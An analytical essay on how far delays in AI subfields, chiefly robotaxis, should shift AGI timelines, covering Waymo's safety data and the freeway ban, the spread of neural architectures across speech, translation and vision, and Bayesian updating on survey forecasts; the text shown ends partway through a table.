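Christiano's second forecast was wrong by between one and seven months. His first allowed a little over seven years, counting from April 2016, for an event that took almost ten, an overrun of roughly 40%. Dostert's forecast for machine translation was off by a factor of nearly five. Anyone correcting present estimates of AGI should ask whether today's forecasters are more like Christiano or Dostert.

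### How safely robotaxis drive now

Waymo served 14 cities after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas became the fifteenth on 14 September (Chen, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*). In February, the Associated Press reported that Waymo was providing more than 400,000 trips a week, and the company said it was on track for over a million a week by the end of the year. In November, Fortune put the figure at more than half a million (2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*).

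By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

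The human figures come from police records, which miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The advantage also varies by city, mainly because the human rate does. It is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate only varies from 0.52 to 0.86.

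The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, did its own study of about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, was unconvinced because data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones. That is a reason to doubt the exact percentage, but two separate comparisons found a large advantage, and only a very large error in sorting crashes would remove it.

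Both the human and the Waymo figures on the company's page leave out freeways, where the company ran into trouble. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter reports that three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including three outside California.

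Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries. It is hard to accept that they were isolated, because Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over roadworks, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. After it resumed service, the cars did it again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reported two further recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

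The crash rates and the ban are compatible. A car that enters a closed lane harms nobody unless a worker or a truck is in the way, so it can do this repeatedly without adding to the injury count. The regulator was judging a type of mistake that could kill people later.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In about 2014 a friend at Google's project took him on a faultless drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the product was very close. In October 2025 he explained the delay to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said some tasks have a large gap between demonstration and product, especially where failure has serious consequences, and he called the work of closing that gap a "march of nines".

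A nine of reliability is a nine in the success rate, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Karpathy's rule is that every nine takes the same amount of work, so going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%, although it raises the success rate by only 0.9 points instead of 9.

He thought his team at Tesla had gained two or three nines in about five years, which is 1.7 to 2.5 years for each. Four more nines would then take:

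- 4 × 1.7 = about 7 years, if the team had gained three
- 4 × 2.5 = 10 years, if it had gained two

The rule also explains the 2022 tournament team's claim that the first 90% of self-driving takes 10% of the work. If a product needs ten nines of reliability, reaching the first nine means handling 90% of cases and takes a tenth of the effort.

How many nines does driving need? It depends on what counts as a failure, and on whether one counts by the trip or by the mile. Using Waymo's crash rates and assuming a trip of five miles:

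| Driver and type of failure | One failure every | Nines per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration that works 90% of the time | 50 miles | 1.0 |
| Person, injury crash | 265,000 miles | 4.7 |
| Waymo, injury crash | 1.5 million miles | 5.5 |
| Person, serious injury or death | 4.8 million miles | 6.0 |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 90 million miles | 7.3 |

The last row is based on only about three crashes, so it is very uncertain. Patel's figure for people was one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, which is of the same order as the injury rate. But most Americans would take several times longer than seven years to drive 400,000 miles.

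A system that completes 90% of its trips is about 3.7 nines short of matching a human driver's injury rate. At Karpathy's pace, closing that gap would take 6 to 9 years. This probably overstates the gap, because it compares different kinds of failure. When a demonstration fails, an engineer usually takes the wheel and nobody gets hurt. A robotaxi can also fail safely by stopping at the side of the road, which ruins the trip but doesn't count as a crash. Part of the progress towards safe driving came from making cars stop when the software is unsure.

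The table also shows why Karpathy could learn so little from his perfect ride in 2014. A car that fails on every second trip will still give half its passengers a perfect one. To show with 95% confidence that a car has no more injury crashes per mile than a human driver, engineers need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash (3 divided by the human rate per mile). For serious injuries, they need about 14 million miles. Collecting this evidence takes a fleet and years of driving, even if the software is good enough on the first day.

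Karpathy's rule is an impression from one company, and he wasn't sure whether the number of nines at Tesla was two or three. It also depends on growing resources. Failures become ten times rarer with each nine, so engineers need ten times as many miles, real or simulated, to find the same number of failures to learn from. A team would slow down if its fleet and computers stayed the same size, though it could add nines faster than the rule implies if its tools improved fast enough.

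He defines self-driving as the point at which people no longer need a driving licence, and in 2025 he said that point was not near.

### Which delays were about intelligence?

**Rare events** are the cause most closely tied to what AI can and can't do. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and the company equates 270 million miles with 300 human lifetimes of driving. At that rate its cars drive a human lifetime's distance in less than two days, so something the average driver meets once in a lifetime happens to them about four times a week. A person who has never seen a patrol car weaving across a freeway to slow traffic will usually work out what the officer wants, but the Waymo car on Interstate 280 did not slow down.

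Earlier systems failed in more basic ways. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the software kept changing its classification of her and that its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

Patel suggested that this cause might matter much less for other uses of AI. He argued that much of the delay went into teaching cars to see reliably and to have enough common sense for unfamiliar situations, and that today's language and vision models provide much of that from the start. Applying such a model to a new field might then be like taking an existing self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was "not 100% sure". He granted that general models bring more ability to a new task than a system built only for driving, but thought they still had many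 gaps. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than those he was describing, which supports Patel's argument. But Waymo's cars still needed repeated corrections for roadworks even after the company had replaced many hand-built parts of its software with learned ones.

Sensors partly make up for a car's weak understanding. People drive with two eyes, while Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Karpathy said that the extra sensors had given Waymo an early start but Tesla's approach would scale better. So far the results favour Waymo, though Karpathy's prediction was about the long run.

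**Onboard computing** limits how much intelligence fits into a car. The model must respond too quickly to wait for a distant data centre, and the hardware has to be cheap enough to put in every vehicle. Tesla designed its computer to use no more than about 100 watts. At 100 watts, ten hours of driving uses 1 kilowatt-hour, or 2% of a battery that holds about 55. A computer ten times as powerful, with the same efficiency, would use 18%. An AI system that does office work in a data centre doesn't have these limits, so driving is a poor guide to what larger models can do.

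**The consequences of failure** raise the standard a self-driving car must meet without making driving harder. Society lets people drive even though they cause thousands of deaths a year, but a robotaxi company with the same record would face lawsuits and bans. Karpathy thinks important software must meet a similarly high standard, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. Christiano expects reliability to hold back programming much less than it held back self-driving cars.

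Regulation and liability have little to do with intelligence, and their effect is easy to exaggerate. Texas legalised driverless cars in 2017 and stopped its cities from making their own rules, yet the public could not ride in one there until Cruise started in Austin at the end of 2022. If permits had been the main obstacle, robotaxis would have spread in Texas years before they did in California, where the rules are stricter. The freeway ban delayed a service Waymo wanted to offer, but the regulator imposed it because of things the cars had done.

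Observers disagree most about Waymo's **city-by-city rollout**. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says that the company has built a "generalizable Driver" and that starting driverless service in a new city has become routine. Critics suspect that engineers still adapt the system to each place. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Both can be true, but the pace of expansion supports Waymo. The company took more than five years after its first public rides near Phoenix to reach six metropolitan areas, then added nine more in less than seven months, from February to September 2026.

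A tourist can rent a car in an unfamiliar city and drive it without preparation. In 2023 Christiano gave roughly an 80% chance that within ten years self-driving cars would be able to do the same, with accident rates matching a human's at a given speed. Waymo's cars match human accident rates, but they need maps of a city before they can drive there.

Costs slow the rollout as well. In 2018 Waymo made deals for up to 82,000 vehicles, yet in August 2025 it had about 2,000 in commercial service, so a shortage of cars doesn't explain the small fleet. Karpathy says the fleet is small because the service loses money once one counts the vehicles, their maintenance and the remote staff, who can, for example, choose a lane when the software can't decide. He suspects these staff help more than passengers realise, though he admitted knowing nothing specific about Waymo. If he is right, part of the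 cost problem is that the company has to pay people to make decisions the software can't.

Most of Waymo's competitors failed. Uber, Lyft and Apple gave up their projects, and Argo AI closed. Cruise was Waymo's closest rival. In October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and stopped. The software misread the collision as a side impact, and the car dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

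The Cruise car's mistake was a perception failure, but regulators suspended the company partly for its conduct, and the decision to stop was financial. Before the crash, Cruise was running cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Texas and had announced plans for Miami and Nashville. If Cruise had stayed in business, robotaxis might have reached ten cities at least a year earlier, without any advance in AI.

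## What happened when AI subfields adopted the same architectures?

Until the late 1980s, a researcher who moved from speech recognition to translation or computer vision had to learn a new set of methods. Today researchers in all three use versions of one kind of neural network, as do many engineers who build self-driving cars and robots. The change came in four episodes, beginning around 1987, 2010, 2017 and 2020. In each, people took a method that worked in one subfield and applied it to others with small changes.

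### From speech to translation

IBM's speech group, led by Frederick Jelinek, treated speech recognition as recovering a message sent through a noisy channel. The speaker has a sentence in mind, but the listener receives only a distorted version of it as sound. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009), Jelinek recalls after-lunch walks on which he and his colleague Robert Mercer discussed where else the method might work. They settled on translation and the stock market, and the group began work on translation in 1987.

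To translate from French, the group pretended that the French writer had first thought of an English sentence, and that the channel had turned it into French. Given a French sentence *F*, their program looked for the English sentence *E* with the largest value of:

P(*E*) × P(*F* | *E*)

The language model, P(*E*), gives the probability that someone would write the English sentence *E*. The translation model, P(*F* | *E*), gives the probability that a translator would turn *E* into the French sentence *F*. By Bayes' theorem, the *E* with the largest product of these two probabilities is the most probable English original of *F*. Speech recognition uses the same formula, with sound in place of French.

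Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, trained such a program on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. English-speaking members there shout "Hear, hear!" when French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!" From the text, the program estimated that "hear" produces no French word with probability 0.584 and one French word with probability 0.416, and that this word is *bravo* 99.2% of the time. If the French sentence is simply *Bravo*, the translation model gives:

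- "Hear, hear": 2 × 0.416 × 0.992 × 0.584 ≈ 0.48, because either "hear" can produce the *bravo* while the other produces nothing
- "Hear": 0.416 × 0.992 ≈ 0.41

These are too close to decide the result, so it depends on the language model. Suppose "Hear, hear" makes up one in 1,000 sentences in parliament and "Hear" alone one in 100,000. The products are then 0.00048 and 0.0000041, so the program prints "Hear, hear".

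The program started without a dictionary, with each of 9,000 French words equally likely to translate each of 9,000 English words. It then estimated which words matched in each pair of sentences, used the matches to revise the probabilities, and repeated the process. For "not", it gave probabilities of 0.469 to *pas* and 0.460 to *ne*, the two halves of the usual French negative.

The first translations were poor. With English limited to 1,000 common words, 48% of 73 test translations were reasonable. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports that Candide translated 45 of 100 short sentences correctly in 1992 and 62 in 1993. In DARPA's 1993 tests, Candide's English was more fluent than that of Systran, the leading commercial system, which used hand-written rules (0.580 against 0.540 on a scale from 0 to 1). But Systran conveyed more of the meaning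 (0.743 against 0.670). Researchers had been writing rules since 1954 without producing a good general translator, but the method had not stopped improving, since Systran's scores were also higher in 1993 than in 1992.

Few people in the subfield had foreseen the change. The linguist Noam Chomsky wrote in 1969 that the probability of a sentence was an "entirely useless" notion, and most experts agreed, according to *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* (Ney, 2012). An anonymous reviewer for the 1988 COLING conference told Jelinek's group that "the crude force of computers is not science". Jelinek calls this a rejection, but the conference proceedings contain *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988).

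Researchers changed their minds quickly after that. According to Whitecomb's *Statistical Methods Gaining Ground* (1992), an IBM speaker apologised at length in 1988 for using no linguistics. By 1992, at a conference in Montreal, Mercer was the star speaker, and many supporters of rules declared themselves empiricists. Mercer predicted that rule-based methods would be "on the scrapheap five years from now". Products took longer to change. Five years later, in 1997, AltaVista's new web translation service ran on the rule-based Systran, and Google used Systran for many languages until 2007. In 2011, when he won a lifetime award, the computational linguist Eugene Charniak said that he and many others had been on a "false track" in expecting the mathematics of language to be based on logic (Brown University, 2011).

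### Deep neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and a deep network has many layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Researchers had trained small networks since the 1980s, but around 2010 they gained large collections of labelled examples and graphics processors fast enough to train big ones.

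In speech, the change began with one component. Recognisers used statistical formulas called Gaussian mixtures to estimate which speech sound best fitted each hundredth of a second. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft put a deep network in their place and kept the rest of the system. The word error rate on telephone conversations fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. (Their starting point was worse than IBM's 15% of 2004 because it was a simpler system that did not adapt to each speaker.)

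Image recognition followed a year later. In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so it can recognise a pattern anywhere after learning it in one place. Its error rate was 15.3%, and the next best entry's was 26.2%. By 2013 most teams had switched to convolutional networks. In 2015 the winning network had an error rate of 3.6%, lower than the 5.1% Karpathy scored when he took the test.

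Translation was slower to change but then changed almost completely. Philipp Koehn, a leading translation researcher, recounts that the field's main contest had one purely neural entry in 2015, and statistical systems beat it. Neural systems won nearly every language pair in 2016, and in 2017 almost every entry was neural. Google reported in 2016 that its new neural system made 60% fewer errors than the statistical system it was replacing.

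Before neural networks took over, speech recognition had made little progress for about seven years, statistical translation was still improving slowly, and the ImageNet contest was too new to have a plateau. A few researchers, including Hinton, had backed neural networks for decades, but most people in these subfields had not expected them to become the dominant method. In 2009 Jelinek wrote that statistical methods were clearly dominant, that speech recognition and translation were still very far from solved, and that new students need not worry about having to change fields in mid-career. He was right that the methods would remain statistical, but within two years a neural network had displaced the Gaussian mixtures, which his group had pioneered.

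### The transformer

The neural translators of 2016 processed a sentence one word at a time, so a computer could not work on all the words at once, and information about early words tended to fade. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had eased this problem in 2014 with attention, a calculation that lets the network draw directly on any word of the source. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, dropped the word-by-word processing and built a network, the transformer, mainly from attention:

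Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Bar-Hillel's passage, in which John's toy box is in the pen, can illustrate how a transformer might update its representation of "pen". This example uses invented numbers and only three words.

1. The network holds a list of numbers for each word. It multiplies the list by three tables of learned weights to get a query (what would help to interpret this word), a key (what this word has to offer others) and a value (the information to pass on).
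2. It multiplies the query for "pen" by each word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Suppose the scores are 0 for "John", 4 for "toy" and 2 for "pen" itself.
3. It divides by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in a key, because longer lists produce larger scores. If *d* is 4, the scores become 0, 2 and 1.
4. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each by their total of 11.11. The shares are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.
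5. It adds up the words' values in those proportions. Two-thirds of the new representation of "pen" now comes from "toy", which favours the playpen over the writing tool.

The tables *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values for all the words, so a graphics processor can update the whole sentence in one operation. The original transformer did this eight times in parallel with different weights, and repeated this through six layers. The formula ignores word order, so the network adds numbers that mark each word's position. The main drawback is that the network must score every word against every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores.

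On a standard English–German test, the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation overlaps with a human one. The best earlier result was 26.4. The older neural translators had also been improving, since they had taken the lead in the subfield only about a year before.

Nothing in the formula is specific to language, so researchers could use it on anything they could cut into pieces:

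| Subfield | Pieces | Best earlier result | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, GLUE test score (2018) | fragments of words | 72.8 | 80.5 |
| Speech, word errors on harder audiobook recordings (2020) | short slices of sound | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Images, ImageNet photos labelled correctly at the first guess (2020) | squares of 14 × 14 pixels | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Protein structure, accuracy score on the hardest proteins (2020) | amino acids | 59 | 87 |

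The gains were uneven. In images and speech, the new networks barely improved on the convolutional ones, though the image network needed much less computation to train. In protein structure, the best entries in the field's contest had scored no more than about 40 on the hardest proteins for a decade. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised that to 59 in 2018, and a redesigned version built around attention reached 87 two years later. Janet Thornton, who had studied protein structure for about fifty years, said she had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, had already announced plans to try it on images, audio and video.

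### The bitter lesson

The best-known explanation of these changes comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that AI researchers keep repeating the same mistake. They build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Later the program stops improving, and a breakthrough comes from search or learning methods that can use far more computation. Sutton attributes this to researchers planning as if the available computation were fixed, when computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The argument also suggests why methods spread between subfields, since a learning procedure can be applied to many kinds of data, while a rule about French verbs doesn't help a program recognise cats.

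The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in a post called *A Better Lesson*, that people were still supplying knowledge, but in different places. They had to build into convolutional networks the fact that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, and they still design each network and choose its training data.

The record gives Brooks a good deal of support. The British researcher Yorick Wilks complained in Montreal in 1992 that IBM's group was quietly adding syntax and vocabularies to its statistics. By 1994 the group's system did reduce verbs to infinitives and reorder English words to resemble French before translating, as Berger and colleagues describe. Wilks (1993) nonetheless conceded in *Developments in MT Research in the US* that the statistical approach had done better than many sceptics had thought possible. AlphaFold's designers built in the triangle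 geometry that distances between amino acids must obey. Sutton himself grants that modern vision systems keep convolution and certain invariances. He also oversimplifies the history of speech recognition. He describes the 1970s DARPA competition as a victory for statistics, but Harpy, which met the agency's target, relied on a hand-made grammar of permitted sentences.

Brooks's objection weakens the advice to build in no knowledge, but the pattern Sutton noticed still holds. The knowledge people build in is now much more general, which is why one design can serve so many subfields.

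A different weakness of the lesson for forecasting is that it doesn't indicate when an approach will succeed. In 1997, two groups in Spain built neural translators that resembled those of 2014. They had chosen the approach that eventually won, but had too little computing power and data for anything beyond toy examples.

### General models against specialised systems

In the fourth episode, subfields began to share trained models as well as designs. In OpenAI's 2020 tests, GPT-3 scored 32.6 on BLEU for English to French, far below the 45.6 of the best dedicated translator. The organisers of the main translation contest first included a leading general model in 2023, and subtitled their report "LLMs Are Here But Not Quite There Yet". In 2024 a general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was among the winners in nine of eleven language pairs. Dedicated systems were still improving when general models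 overtook them, and the 2023 subtitle suggests that even the organisers did not expect this so soon. Kocmi and colleagues report that most participants in the 2025 contest used language models in their own systems, usually by training an existing one further.

*Hy-MT3*, from the Chinese company Tencent, compares general and specialised systems on the 2026 contest's texts. Language models did the scoring, out of 100:

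| System | Type | Score from two Chinese models | Score from an OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | general | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | general | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Hy-MT3 | trained for translation | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Index-Translate | trained for translation | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Microsoft Translator | commercial service | 66.5 | 67.0 |

The general models lead clearly on the first score, but the top four systems are level on the second. Both scores in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) should be read with caution, because one of the two Chinese judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, is also the highest-scoring system tested. In 2025 a Tencent system came first in the contest's automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges then placed it considerably lower. It is still safe to conclude that both kinds of language model perform far better than the older commercial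 service.

Specialised systems still have advantages. Hy-MT3 uses only about three billion of its parameters at a time, and its developers say it beats some models that need more than thirty times as much computation. A study in the 2026 proceedings of the Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation tested translation where data are scarce and private. A dedicated system that adapts to its user's earlier translations was still better overall, though Gemini Pro beat it in 6 of 14 languages.

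Dedicated and general-purpose models are similarly close in speech recognition. In February 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) measured transcription of parliamentary debates, earnings calls and speech addressed to voice assistants. ElevenLabs' dedicated transcriber led overall with 2.3% of words wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro followed with 2.9%, though Google had not trained it specifically for transcription, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. By November a version of Gemini had the lowest error rate on quiet English, 3.9%, in the dictation tests of *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026). The video-call company Zoom's recogniser and GPT-Live were about equal on quiet speech there, but Zoom's got 34.7% of whispered words wrong, compared with 8.8% for GPT-Live.

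Even the dedicated speech recognisers now use parts of general models. In the March 2026 ranking from *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), six of the ten most accurate systems join a speech network to a language model. The most accurate system had an average error rate of 5.4%. The tenth, which has an older type of output stage, had an error rate of 6.05% but transcribed an hour of sound in about a second, more than six times as fast. Anyone with millions of hours to transcribe may well prefer the faster system.

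### Cars and robots

Developers of self-driving cars adopted each of these methods soon after it appeared. In *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says that convolutional networks improved how the cars detected objects from about 2012. After 2017, transformers helped with harder tasks, such as predicting other road users' behavior and planning the car's own path. Dolgov compares traffic to a sentence, because each movement follows from the last but the whole scene matters. Waymo later began combining its own driving models with models trained on images and text, which add general knowledge of the world. The biggest models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a large one and uses it to train a smaller one.

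In early 2023, participants in an online forum debated whether self-driving cars had lagged because engineers were slow to make such changes. One blamed sensors, arguing that Waymo's lidar made driving easier than it is for people and Tesla's low-resolution cameras made it harder, so people could learn little about neural networks from Tesla's struggles. Another replied that AI was approaching AGI through single systems trained end to end, while car companies were still combining special-purpose modules and hand-written rules. He said they did this partly from habit and partly because an end-to-end system is frightening when failures kill people. He had bet that cars would reach human performance once companies switched to end-to-end systems. A third pointed out that Tesla had already replaced many of its modules with one large vision network and kept hand-built parts mainly for planning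 the route through traffic, which he thought was the easier problem.

Tesla then ran something close to the experiment. In early 2024 it replaced some 300,000 lines of hand-written driving code with a network trained on video. The software improved, but almost three years later Tesla's robotaxis still operate in only a few cities. Waymo, which uses learned models but also keeps lidar, radar and detailed maps, is far ahead. Tesla also has fewer sensors, so this isn't a clean test of the bet, but it fits Dolgov's account. He says that an end-to-end model makes a great demonstration "almost out of the box" and can support a driver-assistance system, but is "just not enough" to remove the driver, because the hard problems are in the last 0.0001% of cases. Waymo's public description of its software in late 2025 includes a separate onboard check on the path the learned model proposes. So hand-built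 modules probably explain some of the delay in self-driving, but changing the architecture has not removed the need for years of work on rare events.

Robot builders adopted the transformer by treating movement as another language. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) divides the range of each arm movement into 256 steps and writes an action as a short string of numbers. A model already trained on images and text learns to produce these strings. On tasks and objects absent from the robot's training data, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for its predecessor, which lacked that general training. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes where they had never been. Older methods had made so little headway with unfamiliar objects that Aaron Dollar, in Hanson's survey, estimated that twenty years of progress in grasping had covered less than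 1% of the distance to human ability.

Robots still lack data on the scale that language models had. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments, which would take over a billion hours to read aloud. Generalist AI's robot dataset, one of the largest in late 2025, held 270,000 hours of recorded movement, less than one four-thousandth as much. People had already written the text for other reasons, but someone has to record nearly all the robot data on purpose. Simulation and video of people at work may fill part of the gap, but video doesn't record how hard a hand is gripping.

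### Why a constant pace fails across a change of method

Suppose a subfield covers 1% of the distance to human level each year for 20 years. Researchers then adopt a new method and cover 10% a year. The extrapolation argument projects the average pace so far, which gives these forecasts:

| Year of the forecast | Distance covered | Years left at the average pace | Actual years left |
|---|---|---|---|
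| 20 | 20% | 80 | 8 |
| 22 | 40% | 33 | 6 |
| 24 | 60% | 16 | 4 |
| 26 | 80% | 6.5 | 2 |

At year 20, the forecast is too long by a factor of ten, even though the forecaster has measured the past perfectly. When the subfield is 80% of the way there, the forecast is still too long by a factor of more than three, because the average includes the slow years.

Translation came close to this pattern. Rico Sennrich, then at the University of Edinburgh, compared successive English–German systems on a single test. Edinburgh's statistical system rose from 20.3 to 21.5 BLEU between 2013 and 2016, or 0.4 points a year. At that pace, it would have taken until 2024 to reach 24.7, the score of Edinburgh's neural system in 2016. The neural results from a year earlier would not have been much help in predicting the change, because in 2015 the best neural system scored 18.9 and the statistical one 20.8.

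Projecting from only the latest, fastest years can fail just as badly. IBM's error rate on conversational speech fell from 43% in 1995 to 15% in 2004, about three points a year. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected recognisers to match the 5.9% error rate of Microsoft's professional transcribers by about 2007. But improvements to IBM's method ran out, and Microsoft's system reached that level in 2016 with a different method. The same thing would happen in the invented subfield if the new method stalled at 70%. A forecaster in year 22 would predict human level in six years, but by then the subfield would still need another method to reach it.

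## How far should a delay in one subfield move a forecast for AGI?

A late subfield is evidence that AGI is far away only if such lateness is more likely when AGI is far than when it is near. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, and Bayes' theorem uses it to update a forecast:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

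Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives even odds to AGI arriving within ten years ("near") or later ("far"). She judges that a delay like that of self-driving cars had a probability of 0.8 if AGI is far and 0.6 if it is near. These numbers and all later probabilities for "near" and "far" are illustrative. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, so even odds become 1.33 to 1 that AGI is far, a 57% chance.

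The likelihood ratio is small because many things can delay a subfield even when AGI is near. Permits, small fleets and weak onboard computers would have slowed self-driving cars whether AGI was near or far. A forecaster who thinks the delay had a probability of only 0.1 if AGI is near would get a ratio of 8 and an 89% chance that AGI is far, but she would have to explain why those obstacles would have been absent if AGI were near.

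We can also express the update in years if we assume that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it arrives. A 50% chance of AGI within ten years means a median wait of ten years, and the table shows how different observations change that wait.

| What the forecaster learns | Likelihood ratio | Chance that AGI is far | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50% | 10 years |
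| One subfield came late | 1.33 | 57% | 12.4 years |
| Two came late, for independent reasons | 1.78 | 64% | 15.5 years |
| Two came late, for much the same reason | 1.47 | 59% | 13.3 years |
| One subfield came on time | 0.5 | 33% | 6.3 years |

The second delay in the fourth row has a ratio of only 1.1 because speech recognition and machine translation were both held up by a lack of data and computing power. Someone who knows why one was late learns little from the other's delay.

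The last row follows from the same two probabilities. If the probability of a delay is 0.8 when AGI is far and 0.6 when it is near, the probability of arriving on time is 0.2 or 0.4, a ratio of one half. Delays are common in both cases, so a punctual subfield is stronger evidence than a late one. Anyone who adjusts a forecast because robotaxis were late should therefore make a larger adjustment in the opposite direction for each comparable subfield that kept to its schedule.

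One delay adds about two and a half years to a ten-year forecast. The analogy argument adds far more, since scaling the forecast by Dostert's underestimate for machine translation would turn ten years into 46.

Even the smaller adjustment may be too large, because a forecaster should count each delay only once. Nearly everyone who forecasts AGI already knows that robotaxis came late, and has probably taken it into account. Davidson's isolated forecaster, who has heard nothing about subfields, could apply the full ratio, which would lower her estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to about 6%.

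### Who chose the slow subfield?

These calculations assume that the forecaster picked the subfield before knowing how it turned out. People who cite self-driving cars have usually picked them because their progress was slow.

Suppose there are ten independent subfields, each with the same chance of delay as before. The probability that at least one comes late is:

- 1 − 0.2¹⁰ = 0.9999999, if AGI is far
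- 1 − 0.4¹⁰ = 0.9999, if AGI is near

The likelihood ratio is 1.0001, so learning that some subfield was late should barely change the forecast. The forecaster needs to know how many of the ten were late. Six late subfields would lower the chance that AGI is far to 26%, seven would leave it almost unchanged at 48%, and eight would raise it to 71%.

People can also move from one slow case to the next as AI improves. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "shell game" in which sceptics name a feat that would change their minds, see AI achieve it, and then name another. There is always some task that AI can't yet do, so finding one is weak evidence that AGI is far off.

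Enthusiasts can choose fast cases in the same way. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who grants that one could reasonably ask whether earlier AI proofs only solved famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance, for three decades, as a warning sign.

The best protection against both kinds of selection is a list of tasks and forecasts written before the results came in, such as those in surveys of AI researchers.

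### What researchers forecast and what happened

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. AI Impacts repeated the questions in summer 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger group's answers to the same questions in late 2023. The table gives the median dates for six tasks.

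| Task | 2016 forecast | Later forecasts | Reached | Result against the 2016 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2027 (2022 survey) | about 2024 | on time |
| Transcribe varied accents in noise as well as a typical person | 2024 | 2027 (2022 survey) | 2022, or not yet | disputed |
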